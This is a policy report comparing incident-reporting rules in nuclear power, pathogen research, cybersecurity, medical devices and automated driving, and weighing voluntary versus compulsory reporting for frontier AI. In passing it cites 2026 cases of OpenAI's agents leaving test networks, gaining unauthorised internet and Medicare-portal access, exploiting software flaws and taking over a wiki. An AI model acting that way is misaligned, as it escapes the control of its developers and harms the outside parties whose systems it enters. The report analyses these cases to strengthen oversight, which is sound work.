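Private evaluation can still miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a deep cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over years, and both the NRC's inspectors and INPO's visiting teams had missed it. INPO's evaluations are also secret, so outsiders can't easily judge how well they work.

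INPO's main advantage as a model for AI is that it does not depend on anonymity. Its members know which plant a report concerns and agree to keep the information among themselves. This is more realistic for a handful of AI developers than removing names. The Frontier Model Forum already provides a basis for such sharing, but to resemble INPO it would have to evaluate and rate its members and attach consequences to low ratings. Its published terms include none of these.

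Competition is a bigger obstacle to sharing safety lessons in AI than in nuclear power. Many nuclear companies sell electricity in different regions and run similar reactors, so they lose little by explaining a fault to one another. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an account of why an agent escaped might reveal how they train their models. A neutral body could pass on the lesson without the training details if its staff understood both well enough to separate them.

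INPO also works alongside a regulator that can inspect plants and shut them down. An AI version not backed by compulsory reporting would depend on companies being willing to admit their worst failures to their competitors.

### Early notification across borders

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government made no public announcement until 28 April, after monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Within five months, governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect in October 1986.

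The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's radiological safety. The government concerned must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The government must give the nature, time and exact location of the accident, then promptly supply information that would help limit the harm. Governments may report other nuclear accidents, such as those involving weapons, but have no duty to.

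The convention requires each member to name a contact point, and the Agency keeps its own open around the clock. Governments clearly need similar contact points for AI, since OpenAI sent its Medicare notice to a general inbox. A list of national contacts would be simple to create and would not require governments to agree on much else.

A full AI equivalent of the nuclear accident notification convention would be harder to negotiate. Swedish monitors could detect the Chernobyl fallout without Soviet help, but a government whose systems a foreign AI agent has entered may not find out unless the developer comes forward. The convention also requires governments to report, so an AI version would work only if developers first had to report to their own governments.

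### Lost, stolen and released pathogens

US laboratories must register with the federal government if they possess select agents, which are certain dangerous microbes and toxins, including the organisms that cause anthrax and plague. Under Part 73 of Title 42 of the federal regulations, a laboratory that discovers the theft or loss of a select agent must immediately tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the agriculture department's inspection service, and must also tell law enforcement.

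The laboratory must report a theft or loss even if it later recovers the material. It must also report a release that exposes a worker or escapes the primary containment barriers, whether or not anyone falls ill. It must submit a written form within seven days.

Theft of model weights closely resembles theft of a pathogen, because the thief can copy the weights just as he could grow more of the organism from a single vial. The select-agent rule treats the theft itself as the emergency, but California's AI law does not. An AI rule triggered by theft alone would give officials a chance to act before the thief used the model.

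A laboratory can detect a theft by counting its vials, but someone who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so a developer would need records of who had read the files and how much data had left its network. A government would also have to decide which models belonged on the list. Experts have studied the listed pathogens for years, whereas a new AI model may be dangerous before anyone has tested it properly.

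### Research with dangerous results

Some experiments are dangerous because of what they reveal or create, even if nothing leaks. Biologists call such work dual-use research, since the same result could help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. Dual-use findings are the closest match to dangerous-capability findings in AI, because scientists have to recognise the danger before it has harmed anyone.

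The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, sets the current rules and replaced a policy from 2024. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Work on a biological agent falls into this category if the work could seriously harm society and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making the agent more harmful, helping it spread, making it resist treatment and recreating an extinct agent.

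Research that could produce such an outcome may receive funding after an independent body reviews it. Under the policy, research has this potential only if scientists with relevant expertise would generally expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". They do not need to be confident that it will happen, but a result that is technically possible and highly unlikely does not count.

If federally funded work may meet the definition of dangerous research at any point, the lead scientist must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. The scientist must also notify the institution's review committee and its designated contact. Failing to recognise and report such work can cost both the scientist and the institution their current funding and make them ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years.

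Each applicant must state in writing whether the proposed work falls within the definitions, and the independent body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. Institutions must also report annually any dangerous or potentially dangerous research they carry out with money from other sources. The government treats this information as proprietary where appropriate.

Parts of the system were still unfinished in late 2026. Funding agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, which have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review committees. An earlier suspension of federal funding for potentially dangerous work remains in place until the guidance and review procedures exist.

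*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a shift from oversight based on a limited list of pathogens to oversight based on the potential consequences of the research. The broader scope can cover a dangerous experiment on an unlisted organism, but two scientists may judge the same experiment differently. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026) reports that infectious disease experts have warned that the restrictions could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. They object mainly to the funding ban. An AI rule could copy the 24-hour notice without banning the research.

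### What the pathogen rules offer AI

Under the pathogen policy, an expert's judgement about a possible outcome is enough to require a report. An AI rule could require the head of a testing team to notify the government within 24 hours if experts saw a non-trivial likelihood that a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Such a rule, which has no equivalent in California's law, would put the duty on the person closest to the results.

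Audits like those in the pathogen policy would also discourage superficial risk assessments. A reviewer could examine a sample of the models that a developer had declared safe. Penalties for failing to recognise danger would give developers another reason to look for it, but the rules would have to distinguish carelessness from a reasonable mistake about a new technology.

Danger can also be harder to measure in an AI model than in a pathogen. A virologist can often compare an altered virus with the original strain, but an AI model's score depends on its tools, its instructions and how hard the testers tried, so a low score may only reflect a weak test. A developer also can't always stop the dangerous part of the work on its own, as a laboratory can stop one experiment, because the training that makes a model better at dangerous biology may also make it useful for medicine.

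Enforcement for AI would also need a different basis, because the pathogen policy relies on control of federal research money. Institutions that take no such money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and the policy states that stopping all dangerous research would require new legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that private research falls largely outside federal oversight unless it involves select agents. Private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI development, so threatening to withdraw research grants would have little effect.

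The policy does not close this gap for AI models that can do biology. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless the research involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the design in a federally funded laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology. Under the current policy, a privately funded developer that discovers its model can design a more dangerous virus would probably not have to report this.

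## Compulsory reporting in cybersecurity, medical devices and automated driving

Like frontier AI developers, most makers of software, medical devices and cars work without government research money. US regulators have nevertheless required device manufacturers to report injuries since 1984, and companies with automated vehicles to report crashes since 2021. In cybersecurity, Congress passed a law in 2015 to encourage voluntary information sharing, then ordered compulsory reporting in 2022. Dixon and Frase describe this as a shift away from relying on standards and other soft law.

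| Rules | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sharing law of 2015 | Any organisation that chooses to | Technical signs of an attack, or a defence against one | None | Voluntary; extended to 11 December 2026 |
| CIRCIA (US) | Critical infrastructure organisations | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours for incidents; 24 hours for payments | Final rule still under White House review on 11 November |
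| NIS2 (EU) | Larger organisations in essential sectors | A significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report a month later | In force through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of software and connected products | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | Reporting duty applies from 11 September 2026 |
| US medical device rules | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals and other care facilities | Death or serious injury; for manufacturers and importers, also a dangerous malfunction | 5 working days, 10 working days or 30 days | In force |
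| US standing order on automated driving | Companies that the order names | Listed kinds of crash | 5 days, or monthly for minor crashes | In force; amended in June 2025 |

### The 2015 sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to exchange "cyber threat indicators" with one another and with the government. An indicator is a technical sign of an attack, such as the internet address of a server that controls malicious software. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the law's protections, which might also suit AI reporting. The law shields companies from antitrust liability for exchanging this information, and from other liability for monitoring their own systems and disclosing personal information related to a threat. Shared information is exempt from freedom-of-information requests and keeps its legal privilege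 and trade-secret protection. Federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity.

In 2016 CISA, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agency that shares the law's initials, opened a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing, which passes indicators between computers in real time. The figures below come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

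| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 | 252 | 268 | 304 | 150 | 135 | 88 | 105 |
| Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) | 1.7 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 10.3 |

Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, while the number of indicators fell sharply and then recovered. The fall in indicators was mainly due to one federal agency, which had been supplying about 9 million. It stopped in 2022 because of unspecified security concerns about moving data into the service, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. Most of the recovery came from one company, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024 and supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies. The totals are therefore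 a poor measure of how widely organisations were sharing.

The inspector general blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep participants. Some organisations may also have found the service unhelpful. DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found limited progress in improving the quality of the information. Mondaq's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works But Barriers Remain* describes a joint review in which several inspectors general criticised the service for sending everyone the same feed. They also found that some agencies were reluctant to pass on what companies had told them. For the 2025 report, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views and heard from only ten. Those it interviewed found the service useful, but satisfied users may have been more likely to reply.

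The legal protections stayed in place while participation fell, so they were not enough to keep organisations in the service. They expired on 1 October 2025, and Congress took six weeks to restore them. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the lapse appears to have had a limited effect on sharing. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the law, so a permanent loss of protection could have a larger effect.

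Automated sharing is also only one channel. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, credits the law with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked US telecommunications networks. Companies worked with the FBI and other agencies to contain the attackers, and their work led to information reaching 80 other countries. A count of automated indicators would miss much of this collaboration.

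Congress has since extended the law for short periods, and it lapsed again briefly in early 2026. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, has blocked a longer renewal over free speech concerns. Industry groups warned that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

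### CIRCIA and the long wait for a rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022. Covered organisations will have to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. More than four years later, neither duty is in force because both depend on a detailed rule that is not yet in effect.

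CISA published a draft of its cyber incident reporting rule in April 2024. According to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026), it then missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and its own target of May 2026. More than 1,200 people took part in its consultation meetings in June 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White* (2026) reports that the agency also missed a September target before sending the final rule to the White House on 1 October. The final terms were still unknown in November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

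The draft uses examples to separate serious incidents from trivial ones. Mayer Brown (2024) cites a ransomware attack that locks an operator out of its industrial control system as a serious case. A short outage of a business system would probably not count, nor would malware that antivirus software quarantines before it can run. AI regulators could publish similar pairs of examples, such as an agent that leaves its test network and one that tries but fails.

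To preserve evidence, the draft would also require organisations to keep records of a reported incident for two years, far longer than the 90 days for which they typically keep system logs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026), CISA would gain the power to issue subpoenas, and the government could go to court to enforce the rule.

CIRCIA would still miss some AI incidents, because the duty to report falls on the organisation that experiences the incident. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report the intrusion, but the agent's developer might not have to. The hospital might not know that an AI agent was responsible.

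### Evidence from British data breaches

CIRCIA has no results yet, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives some idea of how compulsory reporting affects the number of reports. Since 25 May 2018, the regulation has required organisations to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Most British organisations had no such duty before then.

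Britain's Information Commissioner's Office received about 14,000 reports of personal data breaches in the first eleven months of the GDPR, compared with about 3,300 in the year from April 2017, according to its 2019 review *GDPR: One year on*. The new duty to report probably caused much of this increase, but heavy publicity and much larger fines came at the same time and would also have encouraged organisations to report.

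The office closed more than 12,000 of the cases and found that only about 17.5% required the organisation to take action. Some of the rest may have concerned problems the organisation had already fixed, but officials had to read all of the cases to find the minority that needed more work.

### Staged reports in the European Union

The NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, even if it does not yet understand the cause. The warning has to indicate only whether the organisation suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether the incident could affect other countries. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours of becoming aware of the incident, and a final report is due a month after that notification.

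An incident counts as significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption. Organisations can report other incidents and near-misses voluntarily. Under NIS2, the national authority or its response team must also reply within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, giving initial feedback and, if the organisation asks, advice on limiting the damage.

It is too early to judge whether these duties have improved reporting. EU members had until 17 October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and the following month the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for failing to do so fully. Any change in the number of reports would partly reflect when each country's law took effect.

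The Cyber Resilience Act applies the same 24-hour and 72-hour stages to manufacturers of software and connected products. The final report on an exploited flaw is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The final report on a severe incident that affects a product's security is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. Manufacturers report through a single platform that sends the information to both a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

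Software makers must report a flaw once they have reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited it. In July 2026, before this duty applied, OpenAI's agents exploited software flaws while taking a hacking test. In a similar case today, the software's maker would have to decide whether an AI agent counts as a malicious actor. The wording would let the maker conclude that it does not, even though the flaw would be just as dangerous to other customers.

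### Medical devices

Under US rules, a manufacturer has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA asks for faster reports. Hospitals and other care facilities have ten working days to report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries usually to the manufacturer alone.

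The 30 days generally start when any employee of the manufacturer becomes aware of a reportable event, so a company cannot gain time by keeping a complaint from its managers. Under a similar rule for AI, the period for OpenAI to report its agents' unauthorised internet access could have started in late May 2026, when an internal team noticed the access.

Medical device manufacturers have had to report problems with their devices to the FDA since 1984. In 1986 the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990, but manufacturers still file the great majority of reports. Experience elsewhere in healthcare suggests that it is useful to have several kinds of reporter. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study of emergency care in which staff identified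 most new incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers found others.

Manufacturers still file many reports late. A 2025 BMJ study by Everhart and colleagues examined more than four million manufacturer reports submitted between 2019 and 2022. About 71% were on time and nearly 14% were late, including 9% that arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. The other 15% had missing or invalid dates. These figures exclude events that manufacturers never reported to the FDA.

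The recall of Philips's breathing machines shows how many problems can go unreported. In June 2021 the company recalled millions of machines, many for people with sleep apnoea, because foam inside could break down and release particles that users could inhale. The FDA had received only 30 reports about the foam between 2011 and April 2021. By early 2024 it had received more than 116,000, including 561 that mentioned a death. ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported in 2023 that Philips had held back more than 3,700 complaints over 11 years. Philips says it assessed complaints case by case.

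The later reports do not prove that the foam caused those deaths. Publicity and lawsuits prompted people to report, sometimes about events from years earlier. But a regulator with a few thousand complaints would have had good reason to investigate sooner. The law set a broad standard, requiring a report whenever a device "may have" contributed to harm, but the manufacturer still made the first judgement about which complaints met it.

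In another case, the FDA had the reports but doctors could not see them. To reduce paperwork on well-known problems, the agency let some manufacturers file periodic summaries that did not appear in its main public database. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that the database held 84 reports about surgical staplers for 2016, while the summaries covered nearly 10,000 malfunctions. The FDA then ended the programme and published the old data. Summaries make sense for repetitive reports, but hospitals choosing a stapler needed to know the total number of reported malfunctions.

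### The standing order on automated driving

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standing order requiring named companies to report certain crashes. The order covers self-driving vehicles, such as Waymo's robotaxis, and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Without this window, a company could leave out a crash because the system had switched off a moment earlier.

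The first version required a report on a serious crash within one day and an update within ten. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 allows five days. It also limited the monthly reports of minor self-driving crashes to those likely to have caused more than $1,000 in property damage. Companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. These changes reduce paperwork, but they also mean that fewer kinds of crash are reported, so a fall in reports after June 2025 does not necessarily mean that fewer cars crashed.

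The order gave NHTSA information it had not collected before. Dixon and Frase note that reported crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot increased significantly between 2019 and 2023, to more than 736. The order took effect midway through that period, when Tesla was also selling many more cars, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from better reporting and how much from more crashes.

The counts of different companies are not comparable either. When NHTSA first published data on driver-assistance systems, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes. Tesla had far more of these cars on the road than most competitors, and NHTSA warned that the data did not account for the number of vehicles or the distance travelled. Tesla's cars also sent crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers learned of a crash only if a customer complained or made a claim.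 A company that monitors its products closely can therefore look more dangerous than one that does not. AI developers would face the same problem if a government published raw counts of their incidents.

Individual reports have been more useful than the totals. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas after finding four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with the company's "Full Self-Driving" system on. In one of the crashes, the car killed a pedestrian. The four reports suggested a shared weakness, so NHTSA could start investigating how the system handled poor visibility without knowing Tesla's crash rate.

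A company can report an incident on time and still mislead the regulator. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise filed its first report on time but left out the dragging. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in 2024, and Cruise later admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

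In August 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had reported many crashes months after they happened. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA could notice the delay because each report gave both the crash date and the filing date. If AI reports gave the dates when an event happened, was detected and was reported, officials could check for similar delays.

### Duplicate duties, trivial reports and too few readers

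Governments often add a new reporting duty without removing an old one. By 2023, 22 US federal agencies ran 45 requirements for reporting cyber incidents, according to Insurance Journal's *US Federal Agencies Aim to Streamline 'Hodgepodge' of Cyber Reporting Rules* (2023). *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023) gives a total of 52, including proposed rules. The time allowed ranged from one hour to 60 days, and some rules set no deadline beyond "promptly". Agencies also disagreed about whether an event that a company was still investigating counted as an incident. Some wanted a web form and others an emailed document, so a company had to enter the same facts several times.

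CIRCIA could add to this burden. The draft rule covers 72,000 defence contractors that already report to the Pentagon, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Its main remedy is to exempt organisations that make a substantially similar report to another agency. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA Proposes Sweeping Cyber Incident Reporting for U.S. Companies* notes that the exemption works only if CISA has an information-sharing agreement with that agency. In September 2026 Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

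In 2023 a federal council led by DHS recommended clearer definitions, deadlines and triggers for reporting cyber incidents. The Record's *DHS floats single cyber incident reporting portal* describes the council's idea of a single place to file these reports. AI developers already face a similar mix of federal, state and EU recipients for their reports.

The number of reports is harder to get right. In its CIRCIA draft, CISA argued that a narrow rule would give it too little information to spot trends or give early warnings, Federal News Network reported. CISA estimated that the draft would cover 316,244 organisations and produce 210,525 reports over 11 years, at a cost of $1.4 billion to industry and $1.2 billion to the government, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Morrison Foerster expects far more reports in *CISA’s Very Broad Proposed Rule for “Critical Infrastructure” Entities*. A rule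 for a handful of frontier developers would be much easier to manage, although one company can have many incidents, as OpenAI did in 2026.

Agencies need staff to read the reports they receive, even when those reports are well chosen. In 2009 the health department's inspector general found that the FDA did not consistently read device reports promptly, and rarely acted against manufacturers and hospitals that filed late. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* lists hiring staff to review and share reports among DHS's preparations for CIRCIA. SecurityWeek reported that CISA expected about 25,000 reports a year and requested $116 million for the 2025 financial year to prepare.

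CISA then lost about a third of its workforce in 2025. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026) reports that it has since added more than 200 people to critical roles and expects to add more than 400 in the coming months. In September about 250 prospective recruits were still waiting for security clearance. If CIRCIA takes effect in early 2027, reports could start arriving before CISA has replaced the people it lost.

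## Choosing between voluntary, compulsory and mixed reporting

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report data breaches by their AI agents. They acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. US Representative Josh Gottheimer calls the choice between compulsory and voluntary safeguards a central disagreement in AI policy, MeriTalk reports. Economists have studied a similar choice for decades, because sellers of ordinary products also know about risks that buyers and regulators do not.

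### The case for voluntary reporting

A company that reports voluntarily can be frank. If the reader of a report can fine the company, lawyers will check every sentence and may cut an engineer's admission that "we don't know why the agent did this". Voluntary reports can also be quicker, because nobody has to settle whether an event meets a legal definition. Under California's law, OpenAI had to judge whether its agents had deceived it and whether catastrophic risk had risen before it knew if it had to report the Hugging Face attack to the state.

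Voluntary schemes are also easier to change. California's 2025 definition fits the incidents of 2026 badly, while three federal agencies published guidance on control incidents three months after the attack. A company that can choose what to report also has no legal reason to avoid looking for problems.

Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, proposed a voluntary national hub for reports of AI failures, accidents and security breaches. They ask whether a laboratory that found a new dangerous capability might "quietly patch it up before release". Their hub would let the laboratory report the finding in confidence. Representative Deborah Ross has a bill to support voluntary reporting and tracking of AI flaws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Her earlier bill on tracking AI incidents became part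 of a package of more than 20 bipartisan AI bills, her office announced in *Ross bill included in bipartisan proposal to advance American leadership in AI*.

President Trump favours "self-policing" because he sees the industry as critical to global competition and the stock market, and he has bristled at anything that could hinder it, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). This is an argument against regulation in general, but it would apply less to a short confidential notice than to a licence.

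### The case for compulsory reporting

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, says his reporting bill would ensure that "the U.S. Government has the information needed to act quickly" when a powerful AI system goes wrong. He wants AI to flourish, "but not without accountability and not without human oversight" (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026).

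Voluntary reporting can put companies that disclose incidents at a disadvantage. OpenAI and Anthropic faced hearings, angry officials and weeks of headlines over incidents they had disclosed. A competitor that found the same behaviour in its records and kept quiet would have avoided all of this. Requiring every developer to report removes the competitive advantage of staying silent.

The findings a company most wants to hide are likely to be the ones officials most need. Under a voluntary system, companies may report many small faults frankly, but a company that is a month away from selling shares may not report the theft of a model. A legal duty to report cannot guarantee that the company will disclose the theft, but it makes silence an offence and gives employees a clear rule to cite when managers hesitate.

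### The case for combining them

Dixon and Frase set out the mixed model in 2024 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They compared reporting systems that were compulsory, voluntary or open to the public, and concluded: "In isolation, each of these three frameworks has limitations." Their proposal combines all three:

- **Compulsory reports:** organisations covered by the law promptly report the incidents it lists, which gives analysts consistent data.
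- **Voluntary reports:** companies and individuals report incidents that fall outside the law, including kinds that lawmakers did not foresee.
- **Citizen reports:** the public, journalists and watchdogs report harms they have experienced or uncovered.

Dixon and Frase found that the two main public databases relied on submitted media reports and classified harms differently, so researchers could not easily compare them. By September 2023 one of them, the AI Incident Database, held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents, because several outlets often covered the same event. Dixon and Frase therefore want the federal government to set minimum content for all reports, which each agency could adapt to its field. They also expect that a voluntary channel would reduce resistance to the compulsory one.

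The evidence behind the proposal comes mostly from other sectors. Dixon and Frase cite higher reporting rates, better safety cultures and fewer adverse events in places with compulsory reporting, but those places may already have taken safety more seriously. The public can also see the AI harms they use as examples, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice to people with eating disorders, but can't see what happens in an internal test. Citizen reports would still help with some control incidents. For example, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki.

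In a mixed system, companies can misjudge which incidents they must report. Suppose a developer treats an agent's escape as a near-miss and sends a voluntary report after ten days. If officials later decide that the escape was a compulsory case with a three-day deadline, the developer has broken the law by reporting late. Regulators could reduce this risk by using one form for both kinds of report and by excusing reasonable mistakes about the category.

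### When silence reveals bad news

In theory, companies might disclose bad news even if no law required it, for reasons Sanford Grossman explained in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom explained in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

Suppose five AI companies have each tested a model, and everyone knows they have. The tests estimate how much damage each model will cause: $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $50 million. A company can hide its result but cannot lie about it. An insurer charges each silent company the average expected damage of all the silent companies. The figures in this and the following examples are illustrative.

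| Results still hidden | Insurer's estimate for a silent company | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| $10m, $20m, $30m, $40m, $50m | $30m | The companies with $10m and $20m |
| $30m, $40m, $50m | $40m | The company with $30m |
| $40m, $50m | $45m | The company with $40m |
| $50m | $50m | Nobody, because the insurer can already work out the last result |

In theory, the safest companies publish their results so that they are not judged together with less safe ones. The companies that haven't published then look worse as a group, so the safest of those publish too, and this continues until outsiders can assume that a silent company has the worst result. If frontier AI worked this way, governments would not need to impose a duty to report.

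Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that the process stops early when outsiders cannot tell whether a company has any information to disclose. Suppose there are five more companies that have run no test and cannot prove it, and that their models also cause $30 million of damage on average. If the companies with results of $40 million and $50 million stay silent, the insurer cannot distinguish them from these five. Its estimate for each of the seven silent companies is (5 × 30 + 40 + 50) ÷ 7, or about $34 million. This is lower than the two riskiest companies' results, so they are better off silent, while the company with $30 million still publishes.

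Frontier developers are usually in the situation Dye describes. In late August 2026, OpenAI knew about its agent's access to the Medicare portal and had not told Services Australia. Outsiders could not tell it apart from a company that had never checked its records. A company's worst findings can stay hidden this way even if everything it says is true.

Both models also assume that disclosure itself does not harm the company. A full account of an agent's escape might give away trade secrets or delay a release, so a company with only mildly bad news may keep quiet as well. A government can make silence more informative by ensuring that outsiders know when a company has checked for problems. If developers had to search their agents' logs every month and confirm that they had done so, outsiders would ask why a developer had not reported its results.

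### Why a duty to report can discourage testing

Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell studied a different problem, the disclosure of product risks to customers, in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). They found that once a company has information about a risk, compulsory disclosure is better because customers can use the information. But voluntary disclosure gives companies more reason to acquire the information, since they can withhold it if it is unfavourable, and this can outweigh the benefit to customers of compulsory disclosure.

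A hypothetical developer is considering spending $2 million to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. It expects an 80% chance of a reassuring result, which would bring in $5 million of extra business. The other 20% is the chance of an alarming result, which would cost the developer $15 million in delays and lost sales if it had to disclose the finding. In this simplified example, the developer loses nothing by keeping an alarming result secret.

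| Rule | Expected gain from testing | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is voluntary | (80% × $5m) − $2m = $2m | Test |
| Disclosure is compulsory, testing is not | (80% × $5m) − (20% × $15m) − $2m = −$1m | Do not test |
| Testing and disclosure are both compulsory | −$1m | Test, because the law requires it |

Under the second rule, the duty to disclose leaves everyone knowing less, including the developer, which might otherwise have fixed the problem privately. If testing is compulsory, the developer still expects to lose $1 million, but it cannot avoid the loss by not testing, and officials learn of any alarming result.

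A company can respond to compulsory testing by running a cheap, weak test, so the rule must set a minimum standard or require testers the developer does not control. Writing that standard for AI will be difficult. Nat Purser, whose research institute supports compulsory audits of frontier developers, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing".

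The same problem affects searches for control incidents, such as OpenAI's review of its agents' old tests. If OpenAI were fined for each incident it found, it would have a reason to search less thoroughly or stop early.

Polinsky and Shavell found that the disclosure rule makes no difference under strict liability, where a company must pay for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. The company pays for the harm whether or not it disclosed the danger. This does not hold under negligence law, where the company pays only if it was careless. Crowell & Moring mention two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers or operators. Even strict liability would work poorly for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

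### What a company weighs before it reports

If a company already knows about an incident and considers only money, it will report the incident when reporting costs less than the chance of exposure multiplied by the cost of exposure.

Suppose a report would cost a developer $5 million in legal fees, delays and lost customers. If the developer stays silent and the story comes out, it would lose $20 million, mostly through lawsuits and damaged trust. At a 10% chance of exposure, silence has an expected cost of $2 million, so the developer keeps quiet. If the chance is 90% because the victim is already investigating, the expected cost rises to $18 million, so the developer reports.

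A government has three ways to change the first decision:

- **Raise the chance of exposure above 25%**, through audits, outside monitoring or protection for employees who speak up.
- **Add a fine of more than $30 million**, which brings the cost of exposure above $50 million.
- **Cut the cost of reporting below $2 million**, for example by keeping reports confidential or limiting their use in court.

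California's maximum penalty of $1 million would have almost no effect here, raising the expected cost of silence from $2 million to $2.1 million. The calculation applies only to incidents that the company has noticed. It also leaves out conscience, loyalty to the public and the wish to keep officials' trust, which can lead people to report even when silence would cost less.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

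OpenAI quickly notified Hugging Face, which was already investigating, but was slow to notify Services Australia, which had noticed nothing. This difference is consistent with the models.

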